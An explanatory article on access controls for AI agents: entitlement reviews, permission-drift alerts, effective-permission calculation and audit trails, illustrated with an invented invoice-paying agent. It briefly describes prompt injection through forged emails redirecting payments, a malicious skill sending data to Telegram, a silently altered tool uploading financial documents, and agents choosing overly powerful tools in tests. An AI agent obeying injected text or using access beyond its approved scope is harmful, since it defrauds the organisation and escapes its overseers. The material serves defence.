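# Entitlement reviews, permission-drift alerts and immutable audit trails for AI agents

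## What are entitlement reviews, permission drift and audit trails?

Entitlement reviews, permission-drift alerts and audit trails are controls over what people and programs may do in an organisation's computer systems. An entitlement is permission to do something with a resource, such as read a mailbox or change a supplier's record. In an entitlement review, someone checks the permissions a person or program holds and confirms, reduces or removes them. Permission drift occurs when those permissions grow beyond what an accountable person approved or what the job still needs, and a drift alert reports this when it happens. An audit trail is an ordered record of actions, decisions and permission changes. People call a trail immutable when nobody can alter or delete its entries without being detected.

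Organisations designed these controls mainly for employees and now apply them to AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as capable of "autonomous decision-making and taking action with limited human supervision" (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

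### The vocabulary of access

An invented company makes the terms concrete. It runs an agent that handles supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice that arrives by email, checks it against the order and the supplier's record, and drafts a payment for a member of staff to approve. Priya, the accounts-payable manager, is the agent's sponsor, meaning the named person answerable for its purpose and access. Microsoft, in the documentation of its identity service Entra, defines sponsors as business representatives without technical administrative access, and requires at least one for each agent identity. Priya therefore decides what the agent should be able to do, and engineers change the settings. On day 0 she approves five permissions:

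- read the invoice mailbox;
- read purchase orders;
- read supplier records;
- draft payments;
- post to one chat channel, where the agent reports invoices that it cannot match.

The company's systems represent the agent as an identity, which is a distinct name with some means of proving it. Administrators attach permissions to that identity. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls the holder of permissions a "principal" and describes it as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". If the invoice agent and two other programs log in under one name, the company's records cannot show which of them took a given action.

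A permission covers one form of access, so reading supplier records and changing them require separate permissions. A role is a named set of permissions for everyone who does the same job. An identity can hold several roles as well as permissions of its own, so working out its total access takes some care.

An access token is data that a program sends with a request to show that it is authorised to make that request. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary describes a related, earlier mechanism, the capability, as an "unforgeable ticket". A token can also carry delegated authority. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a delegated identity, which is based on what a person or organisation has authorised the agent to do on their behalf. The token's format determines how much of the delegation history it preserves.

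A tool is a function outside the language model that the agent can operate, such as a database query or a payments interface. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent uses one. The software that hosts the agent gives the model a list of tool definitions. The model writes a structured request, the host carries it out, and the result may influence what the model does next. According to the paper, the model's choice of a tool does not authorize the request. The surrounding system still has to check identities, decide whether to allow the request, enforce that decision and record it.

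A session is one bounded run of the agent, with its own identifier and credentials, such as the run that works through Tuesday morning's invoices. Otsuka and colleagues point out that one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous processes, so a record that names only the agent would not show which run drafted a particular payment.

### Least privilege and the review of employees' access

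Reviewers judge permissions by the principle of least privilege. In *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of their paper, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can interact and shortens investigations, since fewer programs could have misused a privilege. If the invoice agent has never been able to edit bank details, an investigator can rule it out when those details are altered.

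The two authors found it relatively easy to design a system that expresses a fixed set of permissions, and much harder to handle changes to the set. In their example, an administrator wants to know whether a user called O'Hara could read a certain file. The administrator has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara may alter the file's access list, whether O'Hara may alter the rules on who may alter that list, and so on. They concluded that provisions for change matter at least as much as the original specification.

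The CSL Bulletin *People* (1993), from NIST's Computer Systems Laboratory, reported many instances of "privilege creep", in which office staff moved jobs and kept their old access. CSRC's *Personnel / User Issues*, a chapter of the computer security handbook that NIST published in 1995, called it "authorization creep" and named two occasions for changing a person's access: a temporary or permanent change of job role, and the end of employment. The chapter also noted that where requests take a long time, people ask for more access than they need so that they won't have to wait again later.

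The same chapter recommended that each application's manager review every user's access monthly and sign a list of approvals. It chose application managers because systems staff can verify only that accounts match what managers once specified. The application manager is often the only person who knows what access the work requires today.

Such checks go by several names, including access review, access certification and recertification. They also became part of financial control. Martin (2017), in *Importance of Recertification Completeness in the Control Environment*, warned that gaps in them could count against a company under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law on corporate financial reporting. Schira (2018), in *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, explains that when administrators granted and removed access from paper forms, reviewers commonly found accounts of people who had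 left. Now a personnel system can report a departure or transfer to the access system, which removes the old permissions automatically, so later reviews tend to find little. Schira's argument depends on the personnel record being updated when someone's job changes.

### Why agents strain the practice

Personnel departments don't transfer or dismiss invoice agents, so an agent's work can change, or its project can end, without any event that would prompt someone to check its permissions. The taxonomy *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) lists two consequences among its risks: agents' access goes unreviewed when review workflows depend on managers and employees attesting to access, and "orphaned" agents stay active after they are no longer needed.

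Ordinary service accounts, the accounts under which programs run, have the same weakness. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), developers typically create them with long-lived credentials and standing permissions that nobody reviews. The paper also describes agents as worse, because they choose their actions while running, from inputs their developers never saw, and can delegate to other agents. An auditor can read a payroll script to find out what access it needs, but an agent's needs depend partly on the emails it receives. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. Many companies respond by granting too much access. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, describes the usual arrangement as a fixed set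 of credentials covering everything the role might ever need, regardless of the current task.

Agents also gain abilities quickly. Surapani and colleagues call it tool-set drift when an agent approved to read a calendar later gains access to email, files or payments, or when a supplier changes a tool's description. Either change can widen what the agent can do without anyone deploying new code. They cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

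Add-on "skills", packages of instructions and code that a user installs in an agent, are another route. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill meant to chart a user's working hours from local records. It also directed the agent to send the report, along with network settings and traces of past commands, to an outside recipient on the messaging service Telegram. The paper's system flagged 6,590 of 68,312 published skills, nearly one in ten, for taking at least one action that the task did not authorise or require. The system generated the test tasks itself, so the figure does not show how often real users encounter such actions.

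A single agent may also serve many people. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, separates work an agent does on behalf of a user, which that user's own permissions should limit, from work triggered by a schedule or an event with no user present. The invoice agent might do both, answering a clerk's question during the day and processing the mailbox at midnight. Priya therefore has to ask what the agent may do for each person it serves and what it may do alone, whereas a reviewer of an employee's access has one job to consider.

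Some agents start sub-agents, which are temporary helpers that take over part of a task. Surapani and colleagues observe that sub-agents may hold their own credentials, and that one asked only to summarise documents should not inherit the right to change them. Account directories are poorly suited to sub-agents. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* contrasts application identities, which are expected to be stable over the long term and have known owners, with agents that "might be quickly created and destroyed". A monthly review could miss a sub-agent that was created and destroyed since the previous one.

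NIST, in a post drawing on public comments about the concept paper, says many of these difficulties are "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". Industry survey figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite partly support this. Only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. Shared keys are an old problem with a known remedy, and a company that still relies on them will get little from a review designed for agents. Established practice is less suited to handling agents' unpredictable actions and the speed at which they acquire tools. AWS warns in particular against reviewing agents on the schedule used for human users, annually or after an incident, because new tools and instructions can change an agent's permissions much faster than that.

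### Day 20

On day 20 the invoice agent reads an email that asks for payment to a new bank account. It tries to update the supplier's record but gets an access-denied error. An engineer finds the error in a log and fixes it by giving the agent a sixth permission, to edit supplier bank details.

AWS lists this habit as a common issue, in which teams widen an agent's permissions after access-denied errors without investigating whether the access fits the agent's intended scope. The result is "steady privilege creep that no single review catches". AWS gives no figures in this guidance on how often it happens, but the temptation is easy to understand, because the engineer's task was to clear an error and the change did that. The refusal was still correct, since Priya had approved only reading supplier records.

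The new permission is dangerous mainly in combination with the old ones. The 1993 CSL Bulletin explained separation of duties with an accounting example, in which one person requests a payment and another authorises it. A staff member still approves each payment that the invoice agent drafts. That person sees a familiar supplier and a plausible amount, but the account number comes from a record that the agent can now rewrite. Outsiders can also send messages to the mailbox. Surapani and colleagues note that the body of an email can contain hostile instructions to an agent, so a forged request might redirect a payment without anyone breaking into the company's systems.

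The controls handle this event in a cycle that begins on day 0, when Priya approves the five permissions as version 1 of the agent's baseline. A monitoring program then regularly lists what the agent can do and compares the list with the baseline. On day 20 the program finds one permission that is not in the baseline, the right to edit bank details, and alerts Priya. She then carries out a change-triggered review, which is an entitlement review prompted by an event instead of a date. She can remove the permission, accept it, or ask for something narrower, such as letting the agent propose a new account number for a clerk to confirm by telephone. If she accepts it, the six permissions become version 2 of the baseline.

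The audit trail records the engineer's change, the alert, Priya's decision and her reason. It must also record what the agent did in the meantime. If Priya removes the permission after two days, that does not restore any bank details the agent has already changed. Staff need the trail to find those records and check them before money leaves the company.

Comparing permissions with a baseline catches only growth beyond what Priya approved. Suppose the company moves order-matching to another system. The agent no longer needs to read purchase orders, but its permissions still match the baseline, so no alert fires. This is also drift, because the agent has more access than its purpose requires, and it takes someone who knows the work to notice it, as the 1995 handbook said of application managers. Calendar reviews are therefore still needed alongside the alerts, and the audit trail provides evidence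 for them. If the agent has not opened a purchase order for two months, Priya has grounds to remove that permission, and the shorter list becomes the next baseline.

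## How can anyone tell what an agent is able to do?

On day 20, the monitoring program compares the invoice agent's permissions with the list that Priya approved. It needs a current list of everything the agent can do, but no single system in the company holds one. The cloud provider records the agent's roles, the mail service records its mailbox access, and the payments system has its own table of users. An engineer has to gather these records and work out what they permit together.

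### Building the inventory

The inventory starts with finding the agents, which many companies cannot yet do. *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), from the identity software company Okta, surveyed more than 300 security executives. Fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what those agents could access or what they were authorised to do. An engineer can search the identity directory, the cloud accounts, the platforms where staff build agents, and the tool servers (programs that connect agents to tools). An agent that runs on an employee's personal token may not appear in the directory, because its activity looks like the employee's.

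For each agent, the engineer records an owner, a purpose and whose authority the agent uses. The agent may act under its own identity, a user's delegated authority or a mixture of the two. Microsoft said in security guidance from July 2026 that teams "consistently fail to answer cleanly" the question of whose authority an agent uses. Veza, which sells access-management software, counted 824,000 accounts in its 2026 data, 8% of the total, that had working permissions but no human owner in personnel records. The count covers accounts of every kind, so it does not show how many belonged to agents.

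The engineer then collects permissions from five places:

- **Cloud roles**, the sets of permissions that the agent holds at a cloud provider.
- **OAuth scopes.** OAuth is a standard that lets an application use part of an account without the account's password, and a scope names the part, such as reading mail.
- **Tool lists**, the functions that the host software offers to the model.
- **Group memberships**, which can bring new permissions when someone edits the group for an unrelated reason.
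- **Stored credentials**, the passwords, keys and tokens that the agent or its tool servers can use.

A tool list can understate what an agent is able to do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as every operation it can cause, "directly or through a credential or tool server in its reach". Its example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub, which hosts software projects in repositories. One common type of broad token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository open to its user. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools. If an engineer hid the other tools from the model, the token would still permit the changes, and anyone who took control of the tool server could make them. The inventory therefore has to record what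 each credential permits as well as which tools the model is given.

Finally, the engineer rewrites every entry in a common format that lists the identity, the operation, the resource and the origin of the grant. Anyone who later removes a permission needs the origin, because deleting the permission from a role does not revoke it if a group also grants it.

### Calculating effective permissions

A list of grants usually overstates what an agent can do, because companies also set ceilings. A ceiling grants nothing itself and only limits what grants can achieve. AWS offers several. A permissions boundary limits one identity, an organisation policy limits whole accounts, and a session policy limits a single session. According to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, an identity's effective permissions are the intersection of its own policies and its boundary, meaning only what appears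 in both. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* applies the same rule to organisation policies, and AWS applies it to session policies. An explicit denial in any of them overrides a grant. In simplified form:

effective permissions = (grants ∩ boundary ∩ organisation policy ∩ session policy) − explicit denials

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection. When the agent works on behalf of a person, the result must also be intersected with that person's rights, so the agent can do only what both are allowed to do.

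Suppose the engineer runs this calculation for the invoice agent just after the change on day 20. The agent's role grants six permissions. The inventory also lists the agent in a group for finance software, which grants two more: deleting supplier records and approving payments. The boundary and session policy allow all eight. The organisation policy does not allow software to delete financial records, and an explicit denial stops agents from approving payments. The table compares the midnight run, when the agent acts alone, with a daytime session in which it answers a clerk who is allowed to read orders and supplier records and post to the chat channel.

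| Permission | Source of the grant | Midnight run | On behalf of the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Role | Yes | No, the clerk lacks it |
| Read purchase orders | Role | Yes | Yes |
| Read supplier records | Role | Yes | Yes |
| Draft payments | Role | Yes | No, the clerk lacks it |
| Post to the chat channel | Role | Yes | Yes |
| Edit supplier bank details | Role, since day 20 | Yes | No, the clerk lacks it |
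| Delete supplier records | Group | No, outside the organisation policy | No |
| Approve payments | Group | No, explicit denial | No |

The agent's eight grants give it six effective permissions at midnight and three when it answers the clerk. If it used all six to answer the clerk, the clerk could read the invoice mailbox through it. Security engineers call this the confused-deputy problem. The table also shows that if the boundary had listed only the five permissions Priya approved, the engineer's change on day 20 would have had no effect.

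The formula assumes that all grants belong to the agent's identity. A resource can also have its own policy, which names the identities that may use it. For most resources in the same account, AWS requires a grant in only one of the two policies. An engineer who reads only the agent's role and groups will miss the grants in resource policies. Encryption keys and roles are exceptions, because their own policies must explicitly allow access.

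Resource policies can also bypass ceilings. If a policy names the agent's role, the boundary and session policy still limit the grant, but AWS does not apply those limits if the policy names the agent's session. Suppose an archive of scanned contracts has a policy that names the invoice agent's session. The agent can open the contracts, even though neither its role nor its boundary includes the archive and the formula therefore gives no access. An explicit denial would still stop the agent, because the bypass affects only implicit denials, where access fails because nothing allows it.

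These rules also apply to only one provider. The mail service and the payments system combine permissions in their own ways, and some permissions depend on conditions such as the time of day or the size of a payment, so the calculation is best treated as an estimate. An engineer can test it by having the agent's identity attempt a few harmless operations, some on the list and some not, and checking whether the results match.

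### Approved, effective, used and needed

Priya can then compare the effective permissions with three other lists. Approved permissions are those in her baseline, used permissions are those that appear in the agent's activity logs over some period, and needed permissions are those its purpose requires. Reviewers often confuse these lists, but each mismatch calls for a different response.

| Mismatch | Example | What it reveals |
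|---|---|---|
| Effective but not approved | Editing bank details after day 20 | Growth beyond the baseline, which should raise an alert |
| Approved but not effective | Drafting payments fails after someone tightens an organisation policy | A broken grant, which may tempt an engineer to add too much access |
| Effective but not used | Reading purchase orders after order-matching moves elsewhere | A candidate for removal |
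| Used but not approved | Bank details that the agent edits before Priya decides | Actions that staff must check and may have to reverse |
| Used but not effective | The agent opens a contract archive missing from its list | A gap in the inventory, or access that someone has since removed |
| Used but not needed | Reading every supplier's record to match one invoice | Excess that usage figures conceal |
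| Needed but not approved | Reading a new supplier website after a change in the work | A decision for Priya about the agent's purpose |

The permissions an agent needs are the hardest to establish, so organisations often estimate them from the permissions it uses. GitHub released a tool that monitors automated jobs and recommends the minimum permissions required to run them. This suits a script that repeats the same steps, but an agent's log depends more on what the agent received during the monitoring period. If the invoice agent consults old purchase orders only at the end of the financial year, a tool using ninety days of logs from earlier in the year would wrongly recommend removing that access. Logs can also make an unneeded permission look necessary. If a forged email leads the agent to edit bank details, that permission counts as used, and a tool that removes only unused permissions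 will keep it.

In their study of add-on skills, Wu and colleagues test more directly whether a task requires an action. Their system runs the skill twice on the same request, once as written and once with the action removed or disabled. A language model then judges whether the second run kept the essential steps and met the user's goal. The answer depends on the request, so sending a report to an outside address is legitimate when the user asks for it and excessive when the user asks only for a summary.

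An initial screen of the published skills marked 8,328 as suspicious, and further checks reduced these to the final count of 6,590. To check accuracy, the team labelled 200 skills by hand, half of them excessive and half harmless. The system scored 94.53% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

That score does not carry over directly to the full collection, where harmless skills are far more common than in the test. If the errors on the 200 skills were split evenly between false flags and missed cases, the system wrongly flagged five or six of the 100 harmless ones. At that rate, the full collection would produce about 3,600 false flags, more than half of the 6,590 flags. If most of the errors were missed cases instead, nearly all the flags could be right. The method is still useful for defining need. The team also rewrote skills so that an excessive action ran only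 when a request called for it, which cut excessive actions by 88.56% while every legitimate task in the test still finished.

### How much access goes unused?

Most published measurements compare effective permissions with used ones, and most come from companies that sell products to close the gap. Parkinson and colleagues repeat a well-known figure, that identities use only 1% of their permissions. It comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which drew on more than 500 risk assessments across AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. The report ends by offering a trial of a permissions-management product that Microsoft was selling at the time.

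The report does not explain how Microsoft averaged across identities, but its other figures suggest why the percentage is so low. More than 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days, and more than half were "super admins", with access to every permission and resource. The three clouds offered over 40,000 permissions, so an administrator who held them all and used 400 would be using 1%. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to an agent with six permissions. The closest comparison for agents is workload identities, such as applications and scripts. More than 80% of these were inactive, and workload identities used less than 5% of their permissions.

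A year later, Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* gave the share as 2%, based on 209 million identities in its customers' clouds. Its total of 51,000 permissions is far too small to include every grant to every identity, so it presumably counts kinds of permission. The rise from 1% to 2% is therefore not good evidence that companies had tightened access.

Two other vendors, Oso and Cyera, jointly examined people's use of business applications. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, 96% of which went unused over 90 days. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that only 4 in 100 workers took any action in most of the applications, and that those who did used 17% of their permissions. If everyone held the same number of permissions, overall use would be about 0.7%, well below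 the 4% implied by the 96% figure. Both reports show that most permissions went unused, but the exact percentage is doubtful.

The result also depends on what is counted. Oso counts a permission as one action on one type of resource, so a salesperson who can read 500 sales records and opens one has fully used that permission. By this measure, the invoice agent would have no excess permission to read supplier records, even if it could read thousands and needed ten. Oso reports separately that workers opened 9% of the sensitive data they could access, and a figure like that would be more useful to Priya. The sample came from companies that already invest in access controls. It covered people, so it does not test the vendors' prediction that agents will use the idle permissions.

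Independent research on GitHub shows one cause of excess permissions more clearly. GitHub runs automated jobs called workflows and gives each a temporary token for its repository. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that 99.8% of 447,000 workflows, from about 213,000 repositories, were over-privileged. That figure counts workflow files that set no permissions of their own and so received the default, which at the time included permission to change the repository's code. It therefore measures how rarely developers changed a broad default. Nobody checked whether each workflow needed that permission.

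GitHub (2023) made the default token read-only for new organisations but left existing ones unchanged. Huang and Lin, in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, compared 18,938 workflows and found that the share with no permissions set fell from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024. All the projects dated from before 2023, so the new default would not have reached them automatically. About three-quarters of the workflows still relied on their default, which is a good reason to create agents with read-only access and make people ask for more.

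Excess access does more harm if agents tend to use it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases. This gives some support to the vendors' worry, though test scenarios don't establish how often deployed agents do the same.

### Reach through other agents

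An accurate list of an agent's permissions can understate what the agent is able to do. Suppose Priya removes the invoice agent's right to edit bank details and lets it propose changes instead. A clerk is meant to confirm each change by telephone, but the company replaces the clerk with a second agent, the checker. The invoice agent writes each proposal to a queue, and the checker reads it, looks at the supplier's record and approves or refuses the change. Someone who reviews the agents separately sees that the invoice agent cannot edit bank details and that the checker is doing its assigned job. But if a forged email deceives the invoice agent, the text of its proposal might also deceive the checker into approving the change.

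Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviews of individual permissions miss two kinds of reach. The first is gatekeeping, where an agent can't access something itself but can approve another's access. The second is composition, where an agent can get things done by influencing other agents. Parisel proposes "least autonomy" as an addition to least privilege and gives a way to calculate it.

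The calculation begins with a distance between resources. The company arranges its resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, then departments and so on. For two different resources, the analyst finds the smallest unit that contains both and counts its depth, k, where the whole company has depth 0. The distance is

d = F ÷ 2^(2k+1)

where F is a weight from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the data. Before weighting, two resources that have only the company in common are 1/2 apart. Two in the same division are 1/8 apart, and two in the same department 1/32.

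Next, the analyst checks whether one agent can influence another, either by writing something the other reads or by exchanging messages with it. For a shared resource, the strength of the influence is the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. When the strength reaches a threshold the company chooses, the analyst draws an arrow from the first agent to the second. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own permissions and those of every agent it can reach by following arrows.

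A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy spans a greater distance than a set budget.
- The company has authorised every arrow.
- No arrows create a dangerous combination. An approver must not be able to influence the agent whose access it approves, or be influenced by it, and no chain of influence may join areas that the company wants to keep apart.

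Parisel gives the example of an invented company with a threshold of 0.21875 and a budget of 0.5. One agent writes a finance report and submits evidence to a queue. A second agent reads the queue, decides on the first agent's request and can also read an engineering policy. Finance and engineering belong to the same division, so the distance between the report and the policy is 1.75 ÷ 8, or 0.21875, which equals the threshold. Both agents are within budget, but the analysis flags them because the first agent can influence the second agent's decision on its request.

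The invoice agent and the checker have the same relationship, but Parisel's numbers can miss it. If everything they can read or write belongs to the finance department, the greatest distance is 1.75 ÷ 32, or about 0.055. That is below the threshold, so no arrow appears and the pair passes. But the invoice agent can also post to a chat channel. If the company's tree places that channel in another division, its distance from the supplier records is 1.75 ÷ 2, or 0.875, and the analysis flags the pair. The chat channel changes the result even though it has nothing to do with the risk of fraud, which is the same in both cases. Lowering the threshold would catch the finance pair but would also draw arrows between many other agents.

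Parisel intends the measure for influence across an organisation and leaves interactions within one area to ordinary least-privilege controls. Its shortcomings still matter for an agent like this one. The measure ignores the type of operation, so the distance between reading a supplier's record and rewriting it is zero, and the permission added on day 20 would not have increased the agent's own span. The model also doesn't represent time or conditional approval. People must supply the tree, the sensitivity weights, the approval relationships and both limits, and Parisel leaves it to future work to test how many flagged combinations are real problems.

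Priya can use the theory's categories without its arithmetic. For each agent, the inventory can record whose access the agent can approve, who approves the agent's own access, and which agents read what it writes. Those entries would show that the invoice agent writes the text the checker bases its decision on. An agent's entries also need updating when other agents change, because giving a new agent access to the queue extends the invoice agent's reach without changing its permissions.

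## How is permission drift detected, and when should it raise an alert?

A monitoring program detects permission drift by repeatedly recalculating what an agent can do and subtracting what the sponsor approved. The technique is older than AI agents. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, software that showed administrators the effect of changing an access policy even when they had never written down what the policy was meant to guarantee.

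### From baseline to review

A company can run the comparison in seven steps:

1. Store the approved baseline as a numbered version, with the sponsor's name and the date.
2. Capture an event whenever someone changes a permission, or take a snapshot of all permissions on a schedule.
3. Recalculate the agent's effective permissions.
4. Subtract the baseline from the result.
5. Score each added permission by the harm it could do.
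6. Notify the sponsor if the score passes a threshold.
7. Open a review, and for the most dangerous additions reverse the change until the sponsor decides.

Events and snapshots miss different changes. A nightly snapshot misses a permission that someone grants at 9 a.m. and removes at 5 p.m. Events arrive quickly, but some systems, such as a payments system with its own user table, may not send them. AWS's *List of Amazon Config Managed Rules by Trigger Type* includes rules that run after a change, rules that run at intervals such as every 24 hours, and hybrid rules that do both. The hybrid approach is the safest for agents, and the pseudocode below uses it.

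```
after every change event, and once a night:
    for each agent that the change could affect:
        current = effective_permissions(agent)
        added   = current - approved_baseline(agent)
        for each permission in added:
            if permission is on the pre-approved list:
                record it
            else if score(permission) < 5:
                put it on the weekly list
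            else:
                alert the sponsor and open a review
                if score(permission) >= 10:
                    revoke it until the sponsor decides
```

Suppose the invented company gives a permission 3 points if it changes data, 3 if that data affects payments, and 2 if outsiders can send text to the agent that holds it. On day 20 the engineer's change produces an event. The program calculates six effective permissions for the invoice agent and subtracts the five in version 1 of the baseline, which leaves the right to edit supplier bank details. That right scores 8. Priya receives an alert and the program opens a review without revoking the right, so the agent can keep editing bank details until she answers.

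The score is too low because it is based on the permission alone, and most of the danger comes from the agent also having the right to draft payments. If the company added 3 points for any pair of permissions that breaks separation of duties, the total would be 11 and the program would revoke the new right at once. Revoking it would cause little disruption here, since the agent had worked without it for 19 days, but would cause more if an agent were halfway through a job that depended on the access.

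Comparing each new version of a policy with the sponsor's baseline detects unapproved permissions that a comparison with the existing policy can miss. For example, AWS's CheckNoNewAccess check tests whether an updated policy allows anything that the existing policy does not, and an engineer can run it before the change takes effect. But once an unapproved permission is in the existing policy, later checks will pass it.

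Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, tested a broader comparison. They designed a structured record of an agent's tools, credentials, memory, approval requirements and logging, and filled it in for 13 open-source agents. They then planted 33 changes, such as adding a tool, widening a permission, removing an approval step or switching off logging. Their program found all 33 and classified each correctly. Since the program compares fields in two structured files, the result mainly confirms that the record has a field for each kind of change they planted. They give no false-alarm rate, and the program would miss a credential that an engineer widened without updating the record.

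Their wider list of fields is still useful because the effect of an agent's actions can change while its permissions stay the same. For example, if someone removed the step in which staff approve payments, the invoice agent's drafts would turn into payments.

### The AWS pipeline

The Agentic AI Lens, AWS's guide to building agents on its cloud, documents a complete pipeline for detecting permission drift. Its *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* pairs immediate alerts on policy changes with slower analysis of which permissions agents use.

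The AWS Config service records agents' policies, roles and permissions boundaries and checks them against rules. When a change breaks a rule, AWS Config sends a message through EventBridge, an event bus, to a notification service that alerts the security team in near real time.

The slower part relies on IAM Access Analyzer, which a company turns on across its whole organisation. It looks for agent roles with overly broad or unused access, identifying the unused access by comparing grants with CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests. Staff review the findings weekly, starting with the most severe, and turn them into change requests. Automated functions combine the findings and logs into reports for formal reviews, which AWS says should be more frequent for high-risk agents. Another service, Security Hub, gathers findings from Access Analyzer, Config and the threat detector GuardDuty into one list.

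AWS recommends combining automation with human review because automation alone "produces findings no one acts on", while people working without it review too rarely. AWS places near-real-time alerts on policy changes at the fourth of its five maturity levels for managing agents' permissions, so it evidently expects many companies to lack them.

A company that copies the pipeline will need to add to it, because the only ready-made rule the guide names is too coarse to catch ordinary drift. According to AWS's *iam-policy-no-statements-with-admin-access*, the rule flags a policy only if it allows every action on every resource, so a policy that allows every action in one service passes. The permission added on day 20 covers one action, so it would pass too. The rule also skips inline policies, which administrators write directly into a single role. The guide recommends adding custom rules for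 agents, and a rule that contains Priya's baseline would catch the day-20 change.

The alert also goes to the security team, which may not know whether an invoice agent should edit bank details, so somebody has to add Priya to the recipients. The guide recommends CloudTrail Lake for long-term activity records, but according to *CloudTrail Lake availability change*, AWS closed that product to new customers on 31 May 2026 and directs them to CloudWatch, its general monitoring service. The pipeline's design still works with CloudWatch, but a team following the guide literally will get stuck at its third step.

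### What an observation window misses

The results of unused-access analysis depend on how far back it looks. According to AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer*, an administrator can choose a window of 1 to 365 days, with a default of 90, and the analyser evaluates only permissions that have existed for the entire window. In Security Hub, AWS fixes the window at 90 days.

With a 90-day window, the analyser could not report the permission added on day 20 until day 110. If the agent used the permission in the meantime, even if a forged email prompted it to, the analyser would not report it on day 110 either. Usage analysis can therefore find old access that nobody needs, but it cannot replace an alert on new access.

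The opposite error affects rare but legitimate work, such as the invoice agent's year-end check of old purchase orders. If that check takes one week a year, an analyser with a 90-day window would mark the permission as unused for nearly nine months of every year. A 365-day window is just long enough to capture the annual use, but the analyser then needs a year of data before it can assess any new permission.

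An administrator can archive the finding or write a rule that archives similar ones. The rule should include a reason and an end date, because otherwise it will keep hiding the permission after the company stops doing the year-end job.

The usage data also has gaps. AWS counts denied attempts as access in its records of when an identity last used a service, so an agent that is denied access to a service still appears to have used it. For individual actions, the records cover management operations, such as creating or deleting a resource, but not reading or writing the data inside it, which is most of an agent's work. The records also exclude access granted by resource policies, and AWS tells administrators to treat the full CloudTrail logs as the authority on which requests succeeded.

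### Drift outside the agent's own policy

An agent can gain power while its own role stays as the sponsor approved it. Detecting each way this happens requires a different signal.

| Change | What stays the same | Signal that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| A group gains rights | The agent's role | An event from the group, then a recalculation for every member |
| Someone loosens a shared limit | The agent's role and groups | An event from the organisation policy, then a recalculation for every agent under it |
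| A folder gains sensitive files | Every permission | A scan that updates the folder's sensitivity label |
| A tool's definition changes | The permission to use the tool | A stored fingerprint that no longer matches |
| A tool behaves differently | The permission and the definition | Test requests with known answers |
| The agent gets a new purpose | Possibly everything above | A change to its instructions, triggers or users |

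The invoice agent could gain a permission without any change to its role or group. Its group grants the right to approve payments, and only an explicit denial in the company's policies stops the agent from using that right. If an engineer lifts the denial to help another program, the invoice agent can approve its own drafts. The pseudocode therefore recalculates permissions for every agent that a change could affect.

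A company must collect events from all these places. Prowler's *IAM configuration modifications are not detected*, documentation for a cloud-security scanner, lists edits to group policies among the changes to monitor, as well as edits to users and roles. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* describes another signal, a finding that shows which identities inside the organisation can reach a chosen resource when all the applicable policies are combined. Priya's company could choose the supplier database and learn about new routes to it. The company has to select the resources in advance, and the feature does not work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles.

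Changing a folder's contents produces no permission event. If a colleague saves staff salary records in the folder that holds purchase orders, the invoice agent can read them immediately. The baseline should therefore record how sensitive each resource was on the day of approval, so that a new label from a scanner shows up as a difference. Dutta and Moharir's record has a field for sensitivity, but they don't list reclassified data among the kinds of change for their test.

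#### Tools that change

Companies usually approve a tool once. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing the Model Context Protocol, explains that host software often identifies an approved tool by its name and does not recheck the full definition at each use. In its example, a supplier alters a wallpaper tool to search the user's documents for financial terms and upload what it finds, but keeps the tool's name and version number the same. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, current client software does not alert users when a tool's definition changes.

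A monitoring program can fill this gap with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the definition. Any edit changes the hash, so even a spelling correction will raise an alert. But if a supplier changes the underlying code without changing the definition, the hash will still match.

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 59 tools on 16 published servers for eleven weeks. Seven began to respond differently without a change in version number. Such a difference may be harmless, but without a new version number nobody would have known to check.

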